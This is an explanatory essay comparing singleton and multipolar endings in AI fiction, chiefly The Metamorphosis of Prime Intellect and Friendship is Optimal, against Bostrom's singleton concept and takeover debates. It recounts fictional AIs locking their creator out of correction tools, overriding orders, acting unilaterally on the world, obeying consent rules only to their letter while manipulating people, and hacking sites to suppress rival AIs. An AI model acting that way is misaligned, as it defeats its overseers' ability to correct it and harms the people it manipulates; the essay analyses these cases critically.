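# One Superintelligence or Many: How Science Fiction Ends, and What AI Researchers Took from It

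## What makes an ending a singleton or a multipolar one?

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human, or any group of humans, at nearly every intellectual task. In some novels about such minds, one machine ends up in control of everything, while in others many machines of roughly comparable power coexist and none rules the rest. The AI alignment community (the researchers and writers, many of them on LessWrong and related web forums, who work on making advanced AI act as intended) argues about the same two futures for the real world. That raises the question of how far the fiction has influenced the argument, and whether the lessons people take from it are any good.

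Two of the works compared here put one machine in charge. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which Roger Williams wrote in 1994, it is a supercomputer whose builder, Lawrence, has forbidden it to let a human being come to harm, even through inaction. *Friendship is Optimal*, by the pseudonymous Iceman, appeared in instalments on a My Little Pony fan fiction site in November 2012, and some LessWrong readers helped edit it. In the story, a studio contracted to make an official My Little Pony online game builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia. According to the wiki TV Tropes, the studio gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

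The other two are series with many superintelligences. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published the Culture books between 1987 and 2012, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M*. They are about an interstellar civilisation of thirty trillion people that has ended scarcity, where superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and enormous artificial habitats. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, published three Zones of Thought novels: *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared a Hugo Award, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and *The Children of the Sky* (2011). Their galaxy, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, has four regions, each with a different physical limit on intelligence. They range from the core, where no intelligence can exist, out to the Transcend, where superintelligences called Powers live.

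### Bostrom's definition

The usual word for a world with one ruler is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In particular, such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, including threats from inside, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

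That sounds easy to apply to a novel. It isn't, because the rest of Bostrom's short note stretches the idea in several directions.

The single agency need not be a single mind. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, or an upload (a human mind copied or moved into a computer) that had enhanced itself to superintelligence and taken over the world. Under the definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity would count as a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent, with or without a world government.

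A singleton can also contain great variety. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where independent people pursue their own goals. A machine singleton might stay so far in the background that its inhabitants would almost never notice it, intervening only to guarantee security or a few other minimal conditions. LessWrong's *Singleton* page adds that the diversity would have to stay within strict limits. This makes fiction hard to classify, because the definition depends on what the top agency can do, and a novel mostly shows what its characters do. A book could follow apparently free people from start to finish without ever showing the agency that could stop them.

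Bostrom's oddest examples of a singleton have nobody in charge. If every sufficiently advanced individual or culture came to hold the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency. A singleton could also arise from a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on each other and punish cheats, it is in the holdouts' interest to join, and eventually everyone does. The society is then a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to steer it towards common goals.

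Read loosely, this part of the definition would cover almost any peaceful world whose inhabitants broadly agree. A sensible way to narrow it is to look at what happens when members want incompatible things. If the shared values or the code reliably settle the matter and the losers cannot defect, there is something at the top that can overrule them, but if the losers can go their own way, the agreement was only a habit. The Culture is the hard case because *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) calls it a loose federation, yet its members share a great many values.

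Finally, a singleton cannot have independent rivals within reach. Bostrom would not count a world government on Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. The universe could still hold many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

### Three questions to put to a story

Whether a fictional world ends with a singleton or a multipolar order depends on who can overrule whom, over what domain, and whether anyone can undo the arrangement.

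"Highest level" has to mean the power to overrule other agents. Being the most intelligent or the richest agent is not enough. The domain also matters because almost every ruler is supreme somewhere, as a parent is in a nursery, and a story that stays within one domain can easily present local control as universal.

Bostrom did not make permanence part of the definition of a singleton. He suggested only that one might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Still, nobody can remove an agency against its will if it can prevent every threat to its supremacy. It might still step down, break, or let its members vote it out of existence, so two stories with equally absolute rulers can differ on whether that rule can end. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay about the novel, Williams argued that Lawrence's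 real failure was building a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong.

A government on Earth might collect every tax, draw every border and command the only army on the planet, while colonies on Mars feed themselves, build their own ships and ignore Earth's laws. By Bostrom's rule, that government isn't a singleton, because it can overrule anybody on Earth but not the colonies, which are within reach. A novel about it would still feel like a story about a singleton if it were set entirely in Geneva.

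Small changes to the scenario reverse the answer. If the colonies were so far away that neither side could ever affect the other, Earth's government would be a singleton over its own domain. If they stayed on Mars, but Earth had a weapon they could not resist and could stop them from ever developing a counter to it, Earth would be a singleton even if it never fired the weapon and the Martians went on running their own schools and courts. If the Martians could develop a counter in twenty years and Earth could not prevent it, Earth would have a lead but would not be a singleton.

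The original set-up, with Mars independent, is multipolar, meaning that several independent agencies hold power at the highest level and none can overrule the rest. *Polarity* describes whether a world has one top-level agency or several. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the multipolar case more plainly as one where no single agent takes over the world.

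Writers on the subject count different things, however. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar when several do, whether they cooperate or fight. Bostrom counts agencies at the top instead of superintelligences, so a human world republic with no AI in it is a singleton. A thousand superintelligences that all obey one self-enforcing code would be multipolar for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein but a singleton for Bostrom. Bostrom's count seems more useful for comparing stories, because the number of minds doesn't show who can stop whom.

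### Polarity, kindness and human control

Whether a world has one ruler or many does not determine whether its humans live well or decide anything. A single ruler could be Bostrom's friendly machine, or it could obliterate a civilisation on coming to power, a possibility the LessWrong page allows for. Humans can also fare badly under many rulers. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's account of a multipolar economy in which cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Even if nobody in this economy dislikes humans, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a human needs to live on, and all the income goes to the owners of capital.

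| World | Top-level agencies | Do humans fare well? | Do humans control it? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | One | Depends on how they govern | Yes | Bostrom |
| Friendly machine that nobody can thwart | One | Yes | Not necessarily | Bostrom |
| Ruler that obliterates its civilisation | One | No | No | LessWrong |
| Many superintelligences, humans as minor partners in a coalition | Several | Quite possibly | They have some influence | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein |
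| Many superintelligences in a long war | Several | No, they may die as bystanders | No | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein |
| Cheap machine labour, strong property rights | Several | Owners of capital do | Owners might, through their property | *Superintelligence 17* |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that multipolar outcomes are safer. They imagine that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, which may be enough to bargain with, much as small states get some of what they want by joining coalitions.

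Besides the arithmetic, though, the argument requires that the friendly tenth be strong enough to protect anyone and that the superintelligences not fight long wars, a condition the two philosophers themselves raise. It also assumes that each AI's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. If every developer used the same flawed training method, a thousand AIs might all have the same fault, and none would be friendly.

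### Why a singleton might form, and whether it should

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent top-level agencies may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, prevent a scramble to colonise space that burns up resources everyone might have shared, stop a small group from using a technological lead to harm or rob the rest, and hold off evolutionary pressures that might otherwise push a population into a dreadful state. He also warns that a bad singleton could ruin the whole civilisation. A state that stagnates today has neighbours who can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours. A singleton might also bring costly layers of bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could be a disaster if the other powers were strong enough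 to resist.

A singleton could be likely without being desirable. Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. In 2005 he thought this more likely true than not, partly because of a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. That is rather weak evidence, since the trend could stop with two powers left, or twenty. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central authority, but cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder. He also described a much more abrupt route, in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to keep everyone else from catching up.

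Two further terms describe that route. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in ability that occurs when a machine uses each improvement to make the next. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page points out that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the holder's situation, since one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be of little use for that now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because someone able to destroy it might not survive the retaliation.

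An intelligence explosion might not give one machine a decisive advantage, and that advantage might not lead to a singleton, though people often run the three ideas together. Two machines might undergo an explosion at about the same time, or growth might level off before the leader is out of reach. How fast the growth is and how big a lead has to be are both disputed. An agent with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it, at least until a rival catches up.

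Recent papers on AI policy use the same vocabulary, mostly about states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a version of Bostrom's definition and describes how the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls a similar idea "strategic monopoly", in which rivals' fate depends on the will of one state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) imagines a nation racing to superintelligence in the hope of a military advantage large enough to effectively take over the world. It says this plan may be fundamentally flawed, because advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals. In Williams's novel and Iceman's story, the machine ends up with the advantage.

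## How does one machine take control in The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect, and why does its rule end?

In Williams's novel, the supercomputer Prime Intellect gains its decisive advantage in one afternoon and rules for nearly six hundred years, until two people talk it into a breakdown. The novel contains explicit sexual violence, which Williams warns readers about on his website.

### Three Laws and a fraction

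Lawrence gives his machines the Three Laws of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, as their goals. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey humans unless they order it to harm someone. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

Most of the plot follows from the clause about inaction. A machine that only had to avoid causing harm could comply by doing nothing, but Prime Intellect must also prevent harm. Each new ability therefore adds to its duties, because failing to use that ability could allow harm it might have prevented.

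Lawrence explains in chapter 7 how the machine settles conflicts. For each Law it computes a fraction called the Action Potential:

*Action Potential = impact under the Law of acting ÷ impact of not acting*

When the fraction falls below one, the machine has to act. If treating a patient counts as 2 units of harm and leaving her alone counts as 10, the fraction is 2/10, or 0.2, and the machine treats her. The rule has no margin for doubt, so the machine holds back at 1.001 and must act at 0.999.

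Prime Intellect faces its first real test when a gunman opens fire in a television studio. It refuses to let Lawrence appear on stage again, even on a direct order, because the First Law outranks the Second. Lawrence could probably edit out the association between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine to do it. He later realises that the military staged the attack to see how Prime Intellect would apply the First Law.

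### One afternoon

Lawrence's earlier machines, the Intellects, contain up to six million small processors, which spend most of their time waiting to communicate with each other. A chip company called ChipTec has discovered the Correlation Effect, a loophole in quantum mechanics that lets a signal travel from one point to another instantly, without crossing the space between. ChipTec's engineers can't make it work beyond about six miles, but that is more than enough inside a computer. The company spends $126 million building Lawrence a machine that uses it.

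Two military officials, Blake and Mitchell, want weapons, but Lawrence refuses, and ChipTec decides to close the project in two months unless he has something useful to show. Prime Intellect learns of this by cleaning up the sound of a phone call. It has been puzzling over the Correlation Effect as a low priority since Lawrence first switched it on, but now Lawrence's job and its own existence depend on a practical result.

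Prime Intellect asks for ChipTec's classified test data, and Lawrence holds the pages up to its camera. In less than a minute it develops a new theory of physics in which the Correlation Effect has no maximum range and can move matter as well as signals. Williams writes that this first makes it obvious that the machine is far more intelligent than any human or group of humans.

Prime Intellect's own chips happen to be able to produce the new effects, so it needs no factory and no human help. It teleports Lawrence's briefcase into the air but forgets about gravity, so the briefcase falls. A little later, it teleports Mitchell out of the room.

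Lawrence opens the Debugger, his tool for editing Prime Intellect's associations, and tries to add three restrictions. Each would make an act a First Law violation second in severity only to directly causing a death. The first covers altering a person's position, composition or any other characteristic without permission. The second covers interpreting the contents of a person's mind to understand or predict what they will do. Prime Intellect accepts both. The third covers using any technology to manipulate a person's environment without permission. Prime Intellect rejects it, citing an existing First Law conflict.

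The conflict arises in a hospital less than two kilometres away. Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and riddled with cancer, has gone into cardiac arrest after a huge dose of morphine. Her regular nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has been stealing her painkillers for years, so her chart shows a tolerance she doesn't have. Prime Intellect has just discovered that it can restart her heart. Lawrence's rule against interfering with people's surroundings comes a few minutes too late. It would hinder the rescue, so the First Law gives Prime Intellect a reason to refuse it.

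The first restriction doesn't protect Caroline from interference either. Prime Intellect removes the morphine and then the tumours from her body without asking, presumably because a death outweighs a less serious violation.

But Prime Intellect doesn't understand Caroline's remaining problems, and it can't study human physiology while it is keeping her alive. One of its programs, which looks for new associations, connects its ability to rearrange matter with the fact that it is made of matter. It then copies its circuits into some discarded silicon crystals at the back of the building. The first metre-long block takes fifteen minutes to fill and five to check, and is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. With that extra capacity, Prime Intellect reads the hospital's medical encyclopaedia and finds that Caroline is simply old. Ageing will kill everyone else on Earth too, so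 it now has billions of people to treat.

Blake, meanwhile, has ordered a nuclear strike on the site, using a code that nobody can revoke. Prime Intellect tells him not to worry. One of the first things it did with its new capacity was replace every radioactive atom on the planet with something harmless, while keeping the power stations hot and adjusting the buoyancy of the ships. It saw no good reason to leave nuclear weapons in existence and didn't consult anybody before removing them.

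### Why no rival appears

For a few minutes, Lawrence could probably stop the machine. He thinks there's a good chance that tripping the circuit breakers in the basement would kill it, but he can't bring himself to do it. Williams later faulted him for letting the machine get out of control when he might have prevented it.

ChipTec and Lawrence both expected other machines, which might also have been rivals. The company let Lawrence keep his source code secret because it planned to duplicate the finished product, and Lawrence was content for the world to make as many copies as it wanted. If Prime Intellect had made its discovery two years later, dozens of similar machines with different owners might have been able to make it too. The earlier Intellects existed but didn't have the chips. In chapter 7 Lawrence reflects that some other computer scientist would have built such a machine if he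 hadn't. By the end of that afternoon, though, Prime Intellect could scan and alter the whole planet atom by atom, including any rival machine that someone tried to build.

Prime Intellect doesn't create a rival by accident either. Williams says explicitly that the silicon block is an extension of Prime Intellect, not a second one. The program spreads into the new processors as it would have if ChipTec had delivered another hundred million of them. This creates no new machine with separate memories and its own interpretation of the Three Laws, so Prime Intellect has nobody to bargain with or distrust.

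By chapter 7 there are billions of copies of Prime Intellect, networked in a strict hierarchy. The top copy descends directly from the original hardware and reports to Lawrence. Williams's *So what happend to the Transmigration?* includes an excerpt from an unfinished sequel in which a visitor sees the hardware. It is a lattice of cubes within cubes, larger than the Earth-Moon system and some twelve million light years from the Milky Way. Each of the smallest cubes is an individual Intellect, about a hundred times as intelligent as a human. The largest cube contains about 260,000 smaller ones, and if the next three levels divide in the same way, there are nearly 5 × 10²¹ Intellects. The cube that talks to the visitor still calls the whole lattice "my main processor core".

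On Bostrom's definition, this is still a singleton. The copies share their goals, and only a higher copy can restart one that has crashed.

### From preventing harm to rebuilding the universe

After curing diseases, Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with a simulation called Cyberspace, where people can have almost anything they want and can't permanently die. The characters call this event the Change. According to TV Tropes' summary, Prime Intellect does this to prevent anyone from coming to any harm.

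This is possible because Williams assumes that the universe is itself a big computer, as he explains in *Technical Background*. The Correlation Effect is a first hint of how to get at its workings, much as static electricity was a first hint of radio. So Prime Intellect can rewrite the program that space runs on, rather than having to run a simulated world on a machine somewhere in space. It also recompiles its own code to run on the same computer.

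The First Law pushes Prime Intellect this way because the law never specifies how much safety is enough. In a physical world, a rescuer would have to notice everyone in danger and reach them in time, forever. If people are data that the machine stores, it can restore anyone who dies. By the only standard Prime Intellect has, the Change is a success. Lawrence says that hardly anything has affected the First Law figures since. When someone does die, the Action Potential drops to zero for a moment and the machine brings them back.

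It is a disaster for everybody else in the universe. At the time of the Change there are about four hundred worlds with alien life, and the aliens outnumber humans. Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that left out animals and aliens, so the First Law doesn't protect them. Prime Intellect sees them as a threat, because they might one day learn to do to humanity what it has done to them. The risk is very small but the harm would be very great, so it keeps them all inactive. Caroline calls this murder. Lawrence prefers "inactive", but admits that they are unlikely ever to become active again, and says that he has tried and failed to change the machine's mind. (Williams also wrote a short story about an ancient species on a distant world in the same universe, according to FictionDB's *Upgrade* page.)

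With the aliens gone, one agency controls the entire universe. The Correlation Effect works at any distance, so a second singleton couldn't have survived by being far away. Every alien civilisation is within reach and therefore a possible rival. Prime Intellect disposes of them all, although it has no desire to rule.

Lawrence can't intervene either. On the first night, while Prime Intellect was still working on Caroline, it locked him out of the Debugger, so he can look at its associations but not change them.

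### Five minutes of argument

Caroline has been young and healthy again for centuries, and is bored and furious. She has become a Death Jockey, one of the people who seek out painful and lethal experiences under contracts that stop Prime Intellect from rescuing them too early. Nearly six hundred years after the Change, she crosses the artificial planet where Lawrence lives to tell him what she thinks of him. She finds a tired man watching numbers he cannot change, though she had expected him to be in charge. He tells her more than he should.

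The weak point in the Laws is the word "human". People in Cyberspace have turned themselves into animals or given up their bodies, so Prime Intellect can't identify humans by DNA. As Lawrence understands it, the machine counts as human anything that began in a human body and keeps giving the machine tasks. Caroline points out that this is circular, since the Laws require Prime Intellect to serve humans, and it defines humans as those it serves under the Laws.

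The most doubtful cases are people who have told Prime Intellect to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and have done nothing else since. The second restriction Lawrence added on the first afternoon doesn't prevent this, because it only stops Prime Intellect from working out for itself what a person's neurons do. If the person names a neuron and asks for stimulation, it can comply. AnneMarie, the nurse, is in this state, and Caroline drove her to it.

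These people are safe if they are still human; otherwise, the Change has in effect killed them. The machine's doubts show up in its Action Potential for reversing the Change, which fell from 37 to about 12 when AnneMarie lost her mind and has since slowly dropped to 4.6. Caroline starts talking to Prime Intellect while Lawrence's monitor displays this number.

| What Prime Intellect hears | Action Potential for reversing the Change |
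|---|---|
| (Before Caroline speaks) | 4.6 |
| She hasn't considered herself human since the Change, because humans need something to struggle against | 3.8 |
| Some people might become human again if it were reversed, though probably not those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| Nobody ever comes back from pleasure stimulation, and the machine will have to help anyone who orders it | 2.8 |
| Given enough time, everybody will end up that way | 1.4 |
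| The Change will therefore cause far more death than it prevented | 1.12, after wavering |
| Lawrence says that he agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence orders it to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Once the figure is below one, Prime Intellect has to reverse the Change. But Lawrence has already warned Caroline that it doesn't have the resources to do this, so the First Law now requires it to do something impossible.

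He has also explained why he thinks the whole system will then fail. In the original machine, the process that applied the Law would crash, the system would assign more processors to the problem, and those would crash in turn until none were left. In the network, a higher copy can normally restart one that has failed. But no copy is above the top one, and when a copy goes down, every copy beneath it eventually goes down too. Because a single hierarchy controls all the billions of copies, one failure at the top can stop them all.

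The house vanishes, the sky boils, and Caroline loses her body and then her thoughts. In chapter 8 she and Lawrence, apparently mortal, have children in an empty world. Williams explains that another day of life is now worth working for, because they can't be sure of getting one. Elsewhere he contrasts this kind of life with modern technology. People always have a reason to make another spear because spears break, whereas Prime Intellect finishes every job for good. Even so, Williams says he doesn't want to join the couple in their "paradise".

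### Does the argument follow from the Three Laws?

Caroline's best point is that everyone will eventually fall into the trap. Suppose each person has a fixed chance *p* of falling in each year and nobody gets out. The probability of still being free after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero however small *p* is. At one in a million per year, half of the original population would be gone after about 693,000 years, and immortals would live that long. But *p* might not stay fixed. The people who have held out for ten thousand years are probably the least tempted, and if their yearly chance drops fast enough, some of them will never fall in. People in Cyberspace also have children, so the number who are still free could keep growing.

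Even if she is right about that, reversing the Change wouldn't help. Everybody would die without Prime Intellect too, and much sooner. Trying to put an enormous population back into a universe that can't hold it would presumably kill a lot of people at once, which ought to push the fraction up.

The aliens are a better argument for reversing the Change, which might restore life to four hundred worlds while harming a human population that has arguably stopped being human. Lawrence tells Caroline that the aliens account for a lot of the figure, since they look more human to Prime Intellect as humans get stranger. She never makes this argument to the machine, but she mentions the aliens near the end to persuade Lawrence.

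Prime Intellect also has a much easier remedy. If permanent stimulation amounts to death, the machine should refuse to provide it and leave the Change alone. Caroline says the Second Law will require it to help people who ask for stimulation, because they are human, but that law makes an exception for orders that would harm a human. Prime Intellect has refused or restricted requests before, when it wouldn't let Lawrence back on stage and when it began to insist on time limits in Death Jockey contracts. If it accepted Caroline's premises, it should have tightened its control over people. The ban on interpreting minds might excuse it for not knowing what an unnamed neuron does, but Lawrence's last order names the pleasure centre.

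The ending is easier to believe as a software failure. When Lawrence merely says that he agrees, the number falls from 1.12 to almost one, although his opinion is hardly evidence about how many people will come to harm. He never had time to test this part of the system properly, and he doesn't know whether Prime Intellect translated its own code well at the Change. He particularly worries about its rarely used error handlers.

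### What Williams made of it later

Williams shelved his 1982 outline for more than a decade because he had no idea how to finish the story, according to a personal wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article on the novel. After putting the book online, he offered several interpretations of it, which differ on who is in charge at the end.

One problem is that Lawrence built a bad goal system. The Three Laws don't distinguish short-term goals from what Williams calls "supergoals", which define a machine's reason for existing and its ethics, so Prime Intellect has only humans' immediate desires to guide it. Williams thinks that would be enough for a machine meant mainly to pass for human in conversation, but not for one with godlike power. Better goals would make Prime Intellect a kinder ruler, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from ruling. They might even make its rule permanent, because a better-designed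 machine wouldn't fall for Caroline's argument. If the singleton does end, it ends because of the same poor design that made life under it so empty.

The physics matters more to the number of rulers. In his 1982 outline, Williams put a couple of thousand years between faster-than-light communication and access to the universe's own program, which would have given other machines ample time to appear. He shortened that gap in 1994. He doubts that real machines would find such convenient physics, since even a very intelligent machine can't exploit powers that don't exist. He expects a real intelligence explosion to level off closer to his story *Passages in the Void*, in which helpful machines with limited knowledge and control make a mistake and humanity dies out. If Prime Intellect had faced similar limits, it might never have reached the alien worlds, and the universe would have stayed multipolar.

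Williams also doubts that the makers of a real AI would understand it well enough to build a display like the one on Lawrence's monitor. He admits that the plot needs his unrealistic design to reach the last chapter. Without the numbers on the display, Caroline couldn't have seen that she was winning.

The last possibility is that Prime Intellect never stopped ruling. Williams imagines an unwritten chapter 9 in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace, though he grants that at first sight the machine either broke under the load or went mad and abandoned its goals. In this version, the machine would have learned that people don't always need what they think they need, and chapter 8 would be its attempt to keep them happy in the long run by giving them hardship and apparent mortality. Caroline would be livid when she found out, and Williams suggests that the machine's next step might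 be some controlled forgetting.

The sequel starts from that idea. Williams planned to have everybody wake up in Cyberspace after chapter 8, though he said it wouldn't be quite so simple. He also planned to let two new characters succeed where Caroline and Lawrence had failed. In January 2017 he still intended to finish the book, which he said was about half complete.

If Prime Intellect simply broke, its world has one family and no top-level agency. That world could become multipolar when the family's descendants split into independent groups, or sooner if the aliens have woken up. If Prime Intellect abandoned its goals but kept its powers, it might still be able to overrule everyone, in which case it remains a singleton with unknown aims. If chapter 8 takes place in Cyberspace, Prime Intellect is still the singleton it has been since the Change, but it is now hidden, and Caroline and Lawrence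 would have no obvious way to tell.

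## Why does the single mind in Friendship is Optimal never lose control?

CelestAI, the machine in Iceman's story, takes years to do what Prime Intellect does in an afternoon, and it is still in charge at the end. It has some improbable technology, including nanobots, but it relies much more on thinking fast and understanding people very well. Most people hand themselves over to it voluntarily, at least in the sense that they say yes.

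### From a toy company's game to the whole Earth

Hasbro, the toy company that owns My Little Pony, wants an online game for the unexpected new audience of its latest cartoon. It hires Hofvarpnir Studios, whose chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* page, Hanna made an AI character called Loki for an earlier game, and the studio shut Loki down after it showed signs of wanting to take over the world.

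So Hanna, unlike Lawrence, knows the danger before she starts. One of her main reasons for building CelestAI is to prevent someone else's badly programmed AI from destroying humanity. There are hints that she mostly foresees what CelestAI will do and chooses it as the best outcome available.

Iceman's announcement of the story, on LessWrong's *Politics Is Upstream of AI* page, calls the machine an "optimizer", a system that pushes some quantity as high as it can. This one maximizes how well people's values are satisfied, and it may use only friendship and ponies to do so. A person's values are whatever they actually care about, noble or not. For example, Lars, who is getting rich from the game, mostly wants drink and sex, and he gets plenty of both as a pony called Hoppy Times.

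Equestria Online comes out in 2011. CelestAI runs the game and talks to players as Princess Celestia. It awards points called bits, badges and places on high-score tables. Players can only boast about these rewards, but CelestAI uses them to steer those who like to see their numbers go up. It also steers players through affection. David, who is lonely and unlucky in dating, stands up for a bullied pony called Butterscotch, and the two begin a romance while he is still human and she is a character in a game. Over many hours of this, CelestAI presumably learns a great deal about what David wants and what he finds hard to refuse.

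Then CelestAI invents uploading. The process destroys the human body, and the person wakes up in Equestria as a pony. CelestAI negotiates a deal to offer this to the public. Lars is extremely critical of the deal but goes along with it because he can make money and take the credit. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill.

After that, each departure makes the next one easier. When people who do essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for Equestria, life gets worse for everyone who depended on them, and Equestria looks better by comparison. As workers quit, the economy declines without CelestAI having to attack it, and Lars finds that his fortune buys less and less.

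### Dealing with rival machines

A slow takeover leaves time for competitors to appear, a problem Prime Intellect never faced. Copies of Hanna's research are on public websites, and other researchers are trying to build AIs. One depressed programmer accidentally creates a machine that is about to release an artificial plague to lock everyone's face into something like a smile when CelestAI terminates the machine.

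CelestAI also tries to keep anyone from building a rival. It hacks every website it can find that hosts a copy of the research and deletes the files. It also persuades as many programmers who understand the work as it can to emigrate to Equestria. Uploading them satisfies their values, as CelestAI wants, and stops them from building a rival.

CelestAI is probably a singleton by this stage, although people on Earth presumably still have governments and armies. It can already get at the knowledge, experts and machines that any challenger would need. Hardly anyone would notice the change, because outsiders would see only a very successful game and some missing files.

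Stopping the plague machine served the public, but CelestAI would have had a reason to stop a kinder rival too. A second superintelligence with any other goal would want to use some of the same people and matter for something other than friendship and ponies.

### Consent, to the letter

Hanna put limits on CelestAI. It may not upload anyone without their consent or coerce them into consenting. To alter someone's mind, it also needs their spoken or written consent, and the person has to want the alteration at a fundamental level. CelestAI obeys these rules, but it only has to obey their exact wording.

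The wording doesn't require *informed* consent. According to TV Tropes, repeating the right words is enough, even if the speaker doesn't understand them or isn't fit to decide. Rachel, a young girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to an Equestria Experience centre and becomes a pegasus filly named Almond Tart. Few legal systems would let a child agree to the destruction of her body, though it is hard to wish she had stayed with her mother.

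CelestAI treats Lars worse, forcing him to come to one of the centres to talk to it. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and the story suggests that CelestAI has injected a lot of alcohol into his bloodstream to make him easier to manipulate. When he protests that arranging events so that people end up uploading is coercion, it replies that this isn't coercion under the definition in its program.

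His first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed being one, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would decide for himself that he wanted the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did, using the miserable month to get his consent.

Consent normally protects people because whoever is asking for it controls very little of their lives. A surgeon who wants permission to operate can't make the patient ill, close the other hospitals or pick the patient's friends. CelestAI can come close to doing all of that. Suppose Lars would refuse to upload in 999 of the thousand situations he might find himself in. He will still upload, because CelestAI only has to work out in which situation he would agree and put him in it.

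CelestAI can also repeat its offer after every refusal, and a person who accepts once can't go back. If it made someone an offer every month and each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that the person would still be on Earth after ten years would be 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9 per cent. As with Caroline's argument about pleasure stimulation, the people who hold out longest might be the least tempted. But CelestAI can learn from each refusal and improve the next offer, so a given person's chance of giving in probably goes up.

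Even so, CelestAI obeys the rule. The last man on Earth never agrees to upload, and CelestAI lets him die a human. Hanna wrote the rule to protect his body and mind, and it does, but it doesn't require CelestAI to leave him a society to live in.

It isn't obvious what rule would have worked better. If Hanna had required informed consent, CelestAI would have had to explain uploading properly, but it could still have chosen when to ask, and a lonely or dying person may fully understand the offer and accept it because they are lonely or dying. She could have banned CelestAI from influencing the circumstances in which people decide. But everything a popular game does influences its players' circumstances, so a strict ban would have left her with no game. A looser ban would have had to separate acceptable influence from manipulation without leaving a loophole that a superintelligence could find.

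### Who counts as human

Only humans have to consent, so Hanna also had to define what counts as a human. Her definition evidently doesn't require a human body. CelestAI discovers an alien species that most people wouldn't call human, notes that it fits the definition, and assimilates it. Presumably these aliens also get friendship and ponies.

Other species don't fit the definition, so CelestAI has no reason to preserve them, and their planets contain matter it can use. Prime Intellect feared what other species might become, but CelestAI neither fears nor hates them. It takes apart anything outside the definition and turns it into *computronium*, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. It does the same to the rest of life on Earth soon after the last human dies.

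Making a definition like this too narrow is much worse than making it too wide. A definition that is too wide makes CelestAI use some of its computing power to satisfy creatures that didn't need it, while one that is too narrow leads to genocide. Hanna couldn't have found a mistake about aliens by testing the game, since all her players came from Earth.

CelestAI also creates one group of minds itself. After David uploads and becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks, CelestAI gives Butterscotch a neural network of her own, which turns her from a game character into a real person. It keeps most of her history but changes some of it, including the constant bullying. The rule about altering minds doesn't protect her, because CelestAI decides what she will be like before there is anyone to ask. *varieties of doom*, an essay on the many outcomes people mean by AI "doom", describes the ponies made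 for each resident as full people, of comparable moral worth to the uploaded human, who exist solely to play the right parts in that human's life.

### An ending the size of the universe

Within a few decades of the first uploads, the human species is extinct on Earth. CelestAI consumes the planet, then the solar system, the Milky Way and one galaxy after another, and by the end of the story it intends to harvest all the matter in the universe. Nothing in the story travels faster than light, so its probes take a very long time to arrive. CelestAI can wait, because it is immortal and already has more than enough hardware to run Equestria.

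CelestAI keeps expanding because its goal has no upper limit. More computronium lets residents live longer and lets CelestAI bring each of them closer to the theoretical maximum of satisfaction. Another galaxy always adds something, however little, and CelestAI gives no weight to the lives of anyone there who doesn't count as human. Hanna didn't consider this when she wrote the limits.

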